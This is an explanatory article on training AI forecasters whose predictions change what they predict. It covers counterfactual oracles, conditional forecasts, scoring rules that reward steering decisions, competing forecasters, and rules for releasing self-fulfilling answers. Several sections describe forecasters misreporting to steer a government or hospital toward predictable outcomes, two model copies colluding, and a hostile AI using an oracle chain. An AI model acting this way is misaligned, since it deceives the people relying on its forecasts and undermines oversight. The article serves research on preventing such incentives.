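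The AI gains nothing from this panic, and its training is still blind to the effects of its forecasts. But the forecast describes a world where the blank space causes a panic, and nobody wanted to ask about that world. The newspaper could reduce the problem by leaving the space blank on many other days for ordinary reasons, so that readers stop attaching meaning to a blank space.

What people do after an erasure also determines which questions the oracle can answer. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure happens. Armstrong applied this to research funding in *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions. The funders commit that, if they don't see the answer, they will choose two teams at random and fund both for a year. They then ask the oracle which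 team would most consistently outperform the others.

Such commitments can be expensive, but people rarely have to carry them out. One contest participant proposed "erasure insurance", which would pay out only after an erasure. With an erasure rate of 1%, a modest premium could buy a large payout. That payout could fund a thorough experiment, and when no erasure happened, people could read the oracle's prediction of what the experiment would have found.

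### More than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid developers from asking another oracle after losing an answer to an erasure, though developers will be tempted to do so. If the first oracle predicts this second query, its answer will describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, but the developers wanted it to describe a world in which people read neither answer.

For the company that would make 6 if nobody read a prediction, the second oracle would correctly predict 6, because the developers would score it only if they had lost both answers. People would read that prediction 99% of the time, and the company's profit would then rise to 7.8. The first oracle should therefore predict the expected profit, about 7.78. It has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but its forecast includes the effect of the second oracle's prediction.

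The rule is hard to enforce across organisations. A commenter under Dai's post imagines several groups that each train their own stock-market oracle and draw their erasures separately. When one group hides its answer, the others still publish theirs, so the oracles learn from one another's effects. With two such oracles and the same company, each learns to predict 0.7 × 6 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast, and both climb to about 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was supposed to avoid. With an influence map like the bank's, both oracles could gradually come to forecast a likely run, though neither ever received a reward for an answer that people had read. A single random draw shared by all the groups would prevent this, but competing firms would have to agree to go without forecasts at the same moments.

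Oracles can also form a chain through time. In one contest entry, people promise that if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will watch events for a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle's task is to predict that message. The entrant noted that a hostile AI could take over during the week after an erasure and write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would then deliver it to people in the world where no erasure happened. If the people writing the message are also using an oracle, the hostile AI could come from even further in the future. It's unclear whether the AI would want to do this, since it would have to spend effort in its own world to gain power in a different one.

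Participants in the same thread worked out a partial remedy. Whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure, everybody stops using oracles for N days, and erasure insurance covers their losses. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that arises within those N days could still write the message.

### An oracle that can tell

If an oracle could predict with certainty that people would read a particular answer, its reward would be zero whatever it wrote, so training would place no constraint on that answer. The draw therefore has to come after the answer and be unpredictable. A partial clue does less harm. An oracle with evidence that the chance of erasure has fallen from 1% to 0.01% still maximizes its expected reward by forecasting honestly, although it gains much less by doing so.

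The oracle must also be unable to affect the draw. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected reward of −0.24 if the developers score it and zero if people read it, so an oracle that could influence the draw would try to get its answers read. A cryptographically secure random number generator seems an easy precaution for a system as capable as the one Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, although Christiano doubts that researchers will ever really need one to choose their training examples.

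### When the reader changes the answer

Even a perfect counterfactual oracle predicts only what would have happened if people hadn't asked. This is usually what people want from a warning. A doctor who asks whether a patient will soon return to hospital needs to know the risk without extra follow-up care to decide whether to arrange it. Holtman makes a similar point about asking an oracle to identify future dangers, where the best outcome is that people act on the prediction and make it false.

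A depositor reading the newspaper needs to know the chance of a run now that everyone has seen the forecast. The counterfactual oracle doesn't supply this, and its answer may be far off. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong argues that people expect the outcomes with and without a prediction to be similar only because they assume the prediction won't change behaviour much. A very capable oracle might suggest strategies that nobody had thought of. People would then act in ways that hadn't occurred in any erased episode, so the oracle's training would contain no information about the results.

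Several contest entries avoid this problem by asking for work instead of forecasts. Dai proposed having the oracle predict the best posts that would appear on a research forum if nobody saw its answer. Readers would get the research early, and it wouldn't matter that the forum then developed differently. But a government choosing between rescuing a bank and letting it fail needs to know what would follow from each choice. An erased answer covers only what the government would have done without advice, so the government needs conditional forecasts, one for each possible decision.

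## Forecasts conditional on the decision they inform

Suppose a government is deciding whether to rescue a failing bank, and wants above all to avoid a recession. A conditional forecast would give the chance of a recession if the government rescues the bank, and the chance if it lets the bank fail. Climate scientists publish such forecasts when they project global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

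Conditional forecasts also solve the epidemic problem, in which no published probability of a wave could be correct. Boeken and colleagues let the forecaster report a 100% chance of a wave without social distancing and a 0% chance with it. Officials then choose distancing, the wave doesn't come, and both forecasts are correct.

### When the forecast drops out of the question

Boeken and colleagues call a question forecast-invariant if its answer is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. For an outcome Y and an action A, this means

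P(Y | A, do(forecast)) = P(Y | A).

The equation holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome.

The bank could easily fail the first requirement. If the public reads that a recession is likely even after a rescue, people may cut their spending, making such a recession more likely. The government could keep the forecasts private, or ask for forecasts that also specify how the public reacts. A vague description of the action causes a similar problem. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what he would order there. The forecaster could still influence which dish he chooses, and therefore how much he enjoys his lunch.

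The second requirement fails when the person deciding knows something relevant that the forecaster doesn't. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, which the doctors can see and the forecaster can't. With extra care, 60% of frail patients die, compared with 10% of the others. If an alarming forecast leads the doctors to give everyone extra care, 35% of the patients who receive it die. If a reassuring forecast leads them to give it only to frail patients, 60% of those who receive it die. The forecast affected patients only through the doctors' decisions, but it still changed the death rate among patients given extra care. Frailty is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the decision and the outcome.

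A forecaster who could also see which patients were frail could give separate forecasts for the two groups, and each would be forecast-invariant. Alternatively, it could forecast mortality under do(extra care), where the doctors give extra care regardless of frailty. That figure is 35% whatever the forecaster publishes. Ordinary hospital records don't show it, though, because the doctors chose which patients got extra care.

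Boeken and colleagues prove that separation is necessary for anyone who knows only the causal diagram. If the diagram has a path from the forecast to the outcome that bypasses the action, then in some world that fits the diagram, no conditional forecast is correct.

Separation also makes retraining much faster. The crowdfunding website needed several rounds to get close to 60%, because each new forecast changed the campaign's chances again. Forecasts don't change a forecast-invariant target, so a single round of retraining on enough data gives the correct forecasts, provided that people take every action at least occasionally. If a predictor wrongly forecasts that 95% of patients will die with extra care, and doctors therefore never provide it, there will be no data to correct the error.

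### Making the better option look worse

A forecaster who can't affect the result of either action can still affect which action people take. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that ordinary scoring rules reward forecasters for misusing this power. We can apply their numbers, which Hudson repeats, to the government's decision. Suppose the chance of avoiding a recession is 50% with a rescue and 25% without one, and the government takes the action with the better forecast. The forecaster receives a logarithmic score only for that action's forecast, since nobody can observe what the other action would have led to.

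| Forecast with a rescue | Forecast without a rescue | Government's decision | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | rescue | −0.69 |
| 20% | 25% | no rescue | −0.56 |

The dishonest forecaster scores better because a recession with a 75% chance of happening is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The Brier score gives the same ranking, with expected scores of −0.19 for the dishonest forecaster and −0.25 for the honest one. Nobody tests the false claim about the rescue, and the forecast for the action the government took is correct.

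Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but counterfactually incorrect. In their example, a traffic forecaster finds Route A hard to predict. The forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, which sends every driver to the more predictable Route B, and then score well by forecasting Route B accurately.

Hudson's main example is an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted mortality is above 70%. For one type of patient, mortality is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is correct, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care and 20% mortality, while a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care and 90% mortality. Retraining would move the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The forecast with the best expected score is 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.13. Because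 these patients then get no extra care, 90% of them die.

Asking for two forecasts doesn't save these patients if the unit scores only the one it can check. Suppose an honest forecaster reports a 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it. The unit provides the care, and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.16. A forecaster who instead reports 90% without extra care and 95% with it persuades the unit not to provide it, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.09. The dishonest forecaster scores better because the patients' deaths without the care are easier to predict than their survival with it.

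Othman and Sandholm proved that when one forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule reliably leads to the best action, so switching to another standard rule doesn't help. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so a correct forecast of recession gets the same score as an equally confident, correct forecast of no recession. Developers like symmetric rules because they can use them without deciding how good or bad each outcome is.

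If people respond to forecasts in stranger ways, even the forecast for the chosen action can be wrong. Boeken and colleagues keep the true chances at 50% and 25%, but imagine someone who takes the second action only if its forecast is at least 40% and the forecast for the first is at most 40%. Reporting 40% for both then minimizes the expected Brier penalty, at 0.21 compared with 0.25 for honest forecasts. This person takes the second action, whose forecast is 15 points too high. If a coin toss picks the action a third of the time, the dishonest report still has the lower penalty, about 0.22 compared with 0.24.

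A stop-gradient on the decision would remove the reward for misreporting from each training update, but not from the choice among checkpoints.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts in what he called a decision market. People bet on what would happen under each possible action, the decision-maker takes the action with the best odds, and the organiser cancels all bets on the other actions.

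In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) show how an expert could exploit this. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports them, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the forecast for B. If she raises A's forecast to 70% but pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and she earns a reward for correcting A's forecast by ten points.

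Their solution is for the decision-maker to choose at random, with every action having some chance, and to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If d_a is the probability of action a, and S_a is the expected score of its forecast if the decision-maker takes it, then

expected reward = sum over a of d_a × (S_a / d_a) = sum over a of S_a.

Dividing the score by the probability of the action taken cancels that probability in the expected score, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing it. Suppose the government takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. When it takes the unlikely action, it multiplies the score by 100. Under the Brier score, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Reporting 20% for the rescue instead of the honest 50% raises the first term to 0.34, so misreporting now raises the expected penalty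 by 0.09. Unpredictable outcomes still worsen the expected score, but no report can change by how much.

Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make experts strictly prefer to report truthfully only if the decision-maker takes every action with positive probability. If one action were never taken, two experts who disagreed only about that action would expect the same payment for any given report, so no rule could make each of them strictly prefer the truth.

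The organiser's possible loss rises as the decision-maker tries to avoid bad actions. Cutting an action's probability from 1% to 0.01% raises the multiplier from 100 to 10,000, and the worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues calculate how small the probabilities can be on a given budget. If the organiser might owe $1,000 for an action's forecasts before reweighting and can afford to lose $100,000, the decision-maker must take that action at least 1% of the time. In training, a large multiplier on a rare event makes the scores very noisy. Hudson notes that smaller probabilities require more data.

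Choosing at random can also be unacceptable in itself. If the intensive-care unit withheld extra care from a random 1% of 1,000 patients of the type described, about seven more patients would die. Chen and colleagues admit that even their hiring manager wouldn't credibly commit to sometimes hiring the slower developer.

Developers could get the same incentive by scoring only the cases where a random draw, made without regard to the forecasts, picked the action. They wouldn't need multipliers or the exact probability of each action. This design closely resembles the counterfactual oracle, and the predictor must likewise be unable to tell in advance which cases will be scored. The draw also removes confounding, because it doesn't depend on how frail a patient looks. Of the four repairs, random choice comes closest to a training signal blind to the forecast's effects.

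### Paying for good results

An alternative is to give the forecaster a stake in the decision. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) consider an expert who recommends an action, which the decision-maker then takes, and predicts its results. The simplest way to encourage an honest recommendation is to give the expert a fixed share of the decision-maker's gains. The expert then wants to recommend the best action, but has no particular reason to forecast its results accurately.

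To obtain a forecast as well, the decision-maker can sell shares at a rising price. Suppose a full share pays $1 if the economy avoids a recession and nothing otherwise. The expert may buy any fraction of a share, and the price rises steadily from zero to $1 per share as he buys more. He believes a full share would be worth 50 cents if the bank were rescued, so if he recommends a rescue, he buys until the price reaches 50 cents, which gives him half a share. He pays 12.5 cents for a half share he values at 25 cents, so he expects a profit of 12.5 cents. If he recommends letting the bank fail, he buys only a quarter of a share and expects a profit of about 3 cents. He therefore recommends the rescue, and the amount he buys reveals his forecast of 50%.

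For a reported chance p and an outcome y, where y is 1 if the economy avoids a recession and 0 if it doesn't, the expert's profit is

p × y − p²/2.

Twice this amount equals the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for a good outcome. The bonus outweighs what the expert could gain by recommending a decision that predictably leads to a recession.

The mechanism yields much less information when there are more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper payment can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and its expected value to the decision-maker. It can't also reward the expert for stating how uncertain that value is, or how likely each outcome is. They explain that any such reward would favour actions with predictable outcomes. For example, suppose the best action leads to one of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action always leads to the same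 bad outcome. Under their version of the Brier score, an honest forecast earns an expected score of 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

Boeken and colleagues find a partial way around this limit. If the decision-maker knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than Δ, she can pay the forecaster according to the outcome and add a strictly proper score worth at most Δ. The added score is too small to make a worse action pay the forecaster more, but it rewards an accurate forecast for the action she takes. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result doesn't rule this out, because it applies to payments that must work for all beliefs, including those under which two actions are almost equally good.

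With several experts, a payment rule that works whatever they know can't let any of them profit from failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to a ban on short-selling (betting that a share price will fall). Such a rule also can't pay experts according to how much they change the decision-maker's mind, which is roughly how prediction markets pay.

The decision-maker only has to grade the outcome that occurs, so she doesn't have to write down her values in advance. But the forecaster then gains from anything that raises the grade she gives. Hudson objects that this can go wrong if the outcome changes what the decision-maker values or her ability to report it honestly. The forecaster's training is also not blind at all to the effects of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues' ban on rewarding desired consequences rules out this arrangement, which trains the system to pursue good results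 instead of only describing what each decision would lead to.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson avoids grading outcomes by making two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own score for the chosen action minus the average score of its rivals. With two forecasters whose reports for that action are p₁ and p₂, the first one's expected score under the Brier rule is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

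Both forecasters face the same unpredictability, q(1 − q), so it cancels when their scores are compared. A predictable recession raises both scores by the same amount, so it gives neither forecaster an advantage.

Cancelling this reward isn't enough. If both forecasters report 20% for the rescue and 25% for letting the bank fail, the government lets the bank fail and each forecaster scores zero, as they would if both were honest. The government therefore also needs a suitable way to combine their reports. Under Hudson's main rule, it uses the more favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action with the best forecast.

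Now one forecaster can gain by exposing the other's false report. If it changes its report for the rescue to 50%, the government rescues the bank, and the forecaster scores 0.09 while its rival loses 0.09. Exaggeration isn't stable either. If both forecasters claim a 90% chance of avoiding a recession without a rescue, one of them can switch to the true 25%. The government still acts on the other's 90%, so the honest forecaster gains 0.42. In the intensive-care unit, if one forecaster reports 20% mortality with extra care and its rival reports 95%, the patients get the extra care and the first forecaster scores 0.56.

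Hudson's main theorem generalises this reasoning. If at least two forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the action she would choose if she knew them too, and every forecaster is honest about that action. This holds at every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own.

The forecasts for other actions may still be wrong. Suppose one forecaster reports a 0% chance of avoiding a recession if the bank is left to fail, when the true chance is 25%. To gain from this error under the Brier score, its rival would have to report more than 50%, so that letting the bank fail looks better than a rescue. The rival's error would then be larger than the first forecaster's. Under the logarithmic score, the 0% report risks an infinite penalty, so the rival would gain if the decision-maker let the bank fail. Hudson also considers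 a decision-maker who always takes an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. This makes honesty strictly best for every action, but if the reports contain even slight errors, her choices become arbitrary.

Random choice can help here too. The decision-maker can randomise only among actions she would be willing to take if she knew their true chances. The forecasters then have to be honest about all of those actions. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, she never has to risk a catastrophic action.

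Someone who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average all the forecasts instead. With two forecasters, this keeps both honest if the person's preferences satisfy a standard axiom of expected utility theory. With three or more, all of them might understate how good the best action is by so much that none could change the decision alone. The earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024), proves that forecasters will be honest if they can form groups, because the others can then act together against a dishonest one.

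Competition also works with long lists of actions. The decision-maker can repeatedly split the list in two and ask for forecasts for each half, so a list of 1,000 actions takes about ten comparisons. She needs only one comparison if she asks a predictor which action she will end up choosing, then compares that action with all the others together.

Hudson proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only this zero-sum form can work for every set of preferences a decision-maker might have. Developers can change it only by adding an amount that depends solely on the rivals' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers have to build them in.

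### What the competition assumes

The main theorem assumes that the forecasters share the same information. Suppose the chance of avoiding a recession is 50% with a rescue and 45% without one. Both forecasters know the first figure, but the second forecaster thinks the chance without a rescue is 20%. The first forecaster can report 51% for letting the bank fail, and the government will then do so. The first forecaster's error is 6 points and its rival's is 25, so it gains about 0.06 by steering the government to the worse action. In the hiring problem, the expert similarly wanted the manager to hire the developer she knew more about than the market did. The damage in this example is small, since the forecaster gains from steering only if its exaggeration is smaller than its rival's error.

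The two forecasters might also collude. Because their scores always add up to zero, they can't both raise their scores by agreeing to mislead. But the agreement needn't lower their scores either, since each scores zero if they give the same false reports. If both wanted the bank to fail for reasons unrelated to their scores, the scoring would give each a reason to betray the other, but no reason to avoid making the agreement. Two copies of one model might find such an agreement easy to keep.

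Calculus shows what the competition does to a training update. Let D_a be the probability that the decision-maker takes action a, s_a the forecaster's expected score if she does, and r_a its rival's. A small change in the forecaster's reports, with the rival's held fixed, changes its expected zero-sum score by

sum over a of D_a × (change in s_a) + sum over a of (change in D_a) × (s_a − r_a).

The first sum rewards accuracy, and the second is the influence term for the decision. An ordinary score has no r_a, so the second sum rewards steering towards predictable actions. If the rival is an identical copy, s_a equals r_a and the second sum is zero, so training against a copy has the same effect on each update as a stop-gradient on the decision. If the two forecasters differ, the second sum rewards steering towards actions on which the forecaster is more accurate than its rival.

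### Two toy experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true chance of each outcome. The decision-maker had randomly generated preferences and usually took the action that looked best. Hudson let the training signal pass through the forecasts' effect on the decision so that ordinary training would reward manipulation.

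The first experiment compared ordinary training with two zero-sum methods. One trained the predictor against a fixed copy that made identical predictions. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different sets of predictions from the same model, and trained each against the other.

Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the actions the decision-maker took. But accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her results stopped improving at about the time the fall began. Under the two zero-sum methods, both measures of accuracy kept improving, and so did her results. Hudson explains that manipulation reinforced itself in ordinary training. The worse the forecast for an action became, the more the predictor gained from preventing that action, and correcting the forecast would have made the action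 more likely.

The second experiment started with a predictor that had already learned to manipulate decisions. Hudson compared the two zero-sum methods with ordinary training that removed the signal passing through the decision. All three reduced the manipulation. Training against an identical copy performed much like removing the signal, as expected from the calculus. The dropout method worked faster, reached higher accuracy and gave the decision-maker better results, though its advantage was statistically significant only over removing the signal, not over the identical copy.

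The reason for that advantage is uncertain. The 2024 version suggests that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during training. The 2025 version suggests instead that when two predictions differ slightly, the more accurate predictor gains from having its action chosen, which can break a bad pattern in training. If the second explanation is right, the influence term that creates the shared-information problem also helped here by exposing errors that the decision-maker's choices had hidden.

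Hudson's main results also held with the Brier score, with averaged forecasts, with more than two predictors, and after pretraining on historical data, so they are less likely to depend on one design choice. But forecasts in the experiments could affect outcomes only through the choice among eight listed actions. The two competitors were also versions of the same network, so the experiments provide little evidence about competitors with very different information.

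### Scoring the error without the unpredictability

The fourth repair works with a single forecaster. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an estimate of the forecast's squared error, without the unpredictability that the Brier penalty adds. Calculating the error directly would require the true probability, but they can estimate the error if the same forecast and action lead to at least two independent outcomes.

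Call the outcomes y₁ and y₂, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With a forecast of p and a true probability of q, the penalty is (p − y₁)(p − y₂). Because the outcomes are independent, its expected value is

(p − q) × (p − q) = (p − q)².

Suppose a forecaster reports 60% for two similar patients, and 60% is correct.

| Result | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens to both | 36% | 0.16 |
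| Event happens to one | 48% | −0.24 |
| Event happens to neither | 16% | 0.36 |

The average penalty is zero, as it would be for a correct forecast of 90%. The ordinary Brier penalty would average 0.24 for the first forecast and 0.09 for the second. Like the zero-sum score, this penalty removes the reward for predictable outcomes. The zero-sum score subtracts a rival's penalty, which unpredictability raises by the same amount, while this one uses a second outcome whose chance variation is independent of the first's.

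With n outcomes under the same action, of which a fraction m are events, the corresponding estimate is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The average of this estimate equals the squared error for any n of at least 2. A small sample therefore doesn't bias the incentive, but it makes each score noisy. If the truth is 50% and the forecast is 70%, the expected penalty from one pair of outcomes is 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. Developers would need many pairs to detect even this 20-point error reliably.

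The method works even when reactions to forecasts are odd. In the case where reporting 40% for both actions beat honesty under the Brier score, honest reports have an expected penalty of zero under the method, and the false ones have 0.0225. The method also doesn't require forecast-invariance, as long as a correct forecast exists, so developers can use it for a single public forecast. On the crowdfunding map, the honest report of 60% has an expected penalty of zero, while 80% has 0.0144.

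However, the estimate only checks forecasts for actions that people take. If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for rescuing the bank, the government lets it fail, and the correct forecast of 25% for letting it fail still receives an expected penalty of zero. Lying no longer scores better than honesty, but it scores equally well. The government could break the tie by sometimes choosing at random, which has the drawback described earlier, or by adding a competing forecaster.

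The outcomes must also be independent. If they have a correlation of ρ, the expected penalty becomes

(p − q)² + ρ × q(1 − q).

Outcomes for patients who catch the same infection on the same ward might have a correlation of 0.3, which would restore 30% of the reward for predictability. At a correlation of 1, the two outcomes always match, and the score becomes the Brier score again. A hospital with thousands of similar patients could get nearly independent outcomes. A government deciding whether to rescue one large bank gets only one outcome, so Hudson's competition is more suitable there.

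Both scores can still reward a forecaster for influencing the outcome when its forecast can do so directly. If a crowdfunding website publishes a forecast of 80%, its estimated error falls if donors push the campaign's chance of success closer to 80%. Under Hudson's score, when two forecasters disagree, each gains if the outcome moves towards its own forecast and away from its rival's. This reward disappears once the forecasts are correct or the rivals agree. Bengio and colleagues' ban would still exclude both methods, because both rank predictors by what happened after publication.

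For the bank-run forecast, the estimated error also removes the preference for extreme answers. If the newspaper covered many similar banks, and their depositors all reacted as the influence map describes, printing 10%, 60% or 90% would each have an expected penalty of zero. The score would give the newspaper's AI no reason to prefer any of the three, although banks would fail nine times as often after a forecast of 90% as after a forecast of 10%.

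## Choosing which self-fulfilling answer to publish

Blind training affects a predictor's estimates for each possible announcement, but it doesn't determine which one to publish. The newspaper's editors could know that 10% and 90% would both come true if printed and still not know which to print.

The separate program that Bengio and colleagues use for such decisions, which they call the Scaffold, questions the predictor before it releases anything. For a question y in context x, a released answer q should satisfy the consistency condition

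q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Q is the trained predictor, which treats publication as an intervention. The condition is f(p) = p with the predictor's estimate of the influence map in place of the true one, because the program has only that estimate.

The program could find consistent answers by checking every whole percentage from 0 to 100. For the crowdfunding campaign it would find one, 60%, and could simply publish it. For the bank it would find three, and for the epidemic none. Sometimes a whole range of answers is consistent, as in the random walk, where every forecast from 25% to 75% came true.

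### Picking one of several

The simplest rule is to publish the first consistent answer the program finds. If it searches upwards from zero, the newspaper prints 10%, and if it searches downwards from 100%, the newspaper prints 90%. A programmer could therefore decide what happens to the bank by choosing a search direction without thinking about it. Blind retraining depends on its starting point in much the same way.

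*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes this problem for AI deployment in general. Details such as the timing, scale and interface of an early release may determine which equilibrium a society settles into, and leaving a bad one later can be difficult or impossible. Developers make these choices when they know least about the consequences. Random disturbances may eventually move people to a more robust equilibrium, but in some models the time this takes grows exponentially with population size.

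Bengio and colleagues instead require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the release program makes. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. If the harm is a bank run, the program compares the predicted chance of a run after each consistent announcement and publishes 10%.

Other criteria on their list, such as how closely an answer satisfies the consistency condition, can't distinguish between the bank's three fixed points, since all three satisfy it exactly. Expected accuracy would be a poor tiebreaker, because it would bring back the preference for predictable outcomes that blind training was meant to remove.

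### Publishing a set of answers

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that leaves it no choice, instead of picking one self-fulfilling answer. A capable system that could choose which self-fulfilling number to report could use that choice to promote outcomes it favours.

It is hard to define when a set is consistent. Requiring only that the set contain the true probability after publication isn't enough, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass, and somebody would still have to choose between them. The range from 0% to 100% also always passes.

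Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone told "10% or 90%" may settle on 90% and act on that. Let f(C) now be the probability of the event if people act on the set C. Then C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

If people act on any part of the set, the resulting probability is also in the set, and every probability in the set can result this way. Several sets may meet this condition. The canonical answer is the smallest one, which lies inside all the others.

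To see why a smallest set exists, let F(C) be the collection of all reactions to parts of C. Adding members to C creates new parts and removes none, so F(C) can only grow. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that any such map has a smallest fixed point. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, it doesn't require people to react continuously.

The canonical set is never empty, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Heitzig interprets f(∅) as the probability of the event when the oracle gives no answer. Every strongly self-consistent set must contain this baseline probability.

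The bank gives a small example. Suppose the chance of a run with no forecast is 5%, the newspaper may print only unbroken ranges, and depositors never react to a range more extremely than they would to single numbers within it. The program builds the range step by step:

1. It starts with the baseline, 5%.
2. If depositors act on 5%, the chance of a run becomes 8.5%, so the range must reach 8.5%.
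3. If they act on 8.5%, the chance becomes 9.4%, and then 9.8%, approaching 10%.
4. No part of the range from 5% to 10% leads to a probability outside it, so the newspaper prints "5% to 10%".

Heitzig proves a general version for continuous maps that never slope downwards. The range runs from the baseline to the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly updating the forecast.

The canonical range leaves out the bank's fixed points at 60% and 90%. Heitzig also defines an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every consistent single number. For the bank, that range is 5% to 90%, which includes all three fixed points but gives depositors very little information. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision, so some discretion remains, but it moves from the oracle to its designers.

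Without the restriction to ranges, the canonical set can have gaps. In Heitzig's example, the consistent forecasts of a startup's success are 10%, 80% and 90%, and its chance of success is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast. Ambiguous forecasts unsettle the founder and pull the chance back towards 40%. The canonical set is a range from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. The even-handed set runs from 10% to 90%, and publishing it would give the startup a 41% chance.

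A set published by a neutral rule still influences people. If the bank's baseline were 59%, the canonical range would be 10% to 59%, but at 61% it would be 61% to 90%. Depositors who read the higher range would probably ruin the bank, and that outcome plays no part in the rule. Heitzig accepts the influence because people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answer, and aims only to remove the oracle's choice of which answer to publish.

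The rule also needs estimates of how people would react to many sets that nobody has published. Only the report that people read produces an outcome to check, and Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

### When no answer is consistent

If no number satisfies the consistency condition, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing one that comes close. The program would look for the smallest residual, the gap between the published number and the predictor's forecast once that number is out:

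|q − Q(y | x, do(publish q))|.

This works well if the best residual is a point or two. It fails badly in the epidemic example, where officials act only on forecasts above 50%. Publishing 50% lets the wave come and leaves a residual of 50 points, while publishing 51% prevents the wave and leaves a residual of 51 points. The program would therefore publish 50% and let the epidemic happen because that residual is one point smaller, even though both forecasts are far off.

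The program could also publish nothing. Bengio and colleagues include an abstention rule, but it responds to predicted harm, not to a missing fixed point. The program withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too far above their level under silence. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) If the chance of a run is 5% under silence, printing 10% roughly doubles the odds of a run, while printing 90% multiplies them by 171. A rule that allows the odds to triple at most would permit the 10% forecast and block the 90% one.

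Developers could add a second limit, such as withholding any answer with a residual above five points. In the epidemic example, the program would then give no answer, so the officials would do nothing and the wave would come. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they assume silence is the cautious option, and that situations where silence carries its own risk need separate analysis.

Heitzig's construction does return an answer here. With no forecast the wave comes, so the set must contain 100%. If officials act on a forecast of 100%, they prevent the wave, so the set must also contain 0%. The canonical answer is "0% or 100%", which is consistent but doesn't help the officials. Conditional forecasts would be more useful to them.

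### Consistent answers can be very bad

Perdomo shows that forecasts of social events can pass calibration tests and still be undesirable. Armstrong goes further and argues that self-confirming predictions can be almost arbitrarily far from what would have happened without any prediction.

He imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and can afford £2 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to the £2 million limit, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. Neither answer depends on the amount of the original cheque, and both stay the same if the £1 is replaced with a penny.

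The donor is an extreme case of a steep influence map. Suppose instead that the donor gives 99.999% of the predicted amount plus £10. The consistent prediction is then £1 million. Raising the £10 to £20, a change too small for anyone to notice, raises the consistent prediction to £2 million.

Armstrong concedes that real donors are rarely like this, and worries more about predictions that prompt a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a profitable company asks a very capable AI for next year's profit, and the AI answers zero. The owner concludes that it has foreseen a disaster, closes the company and makes no profit. If the AI answers ten million dollars, the owner may cancel every safe project and put the money into the one gamble that could pay that much. A long enough number could even encode instructions. A search for self-confirming answers could turn up such a number even if the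 AI isn't malicious.

Limiting the format helps against coded messages, since a whole-number percentage can take only 101 values. But it doesn't stop the owner from reading "zero" and giving up.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A more ordinary version of the problem occurs in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and keeps treating only the patients with the best predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people radiotherapy would have helped.

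To see why the usual checks can miss this, suppose the two groups are equally large and the hospital treats anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

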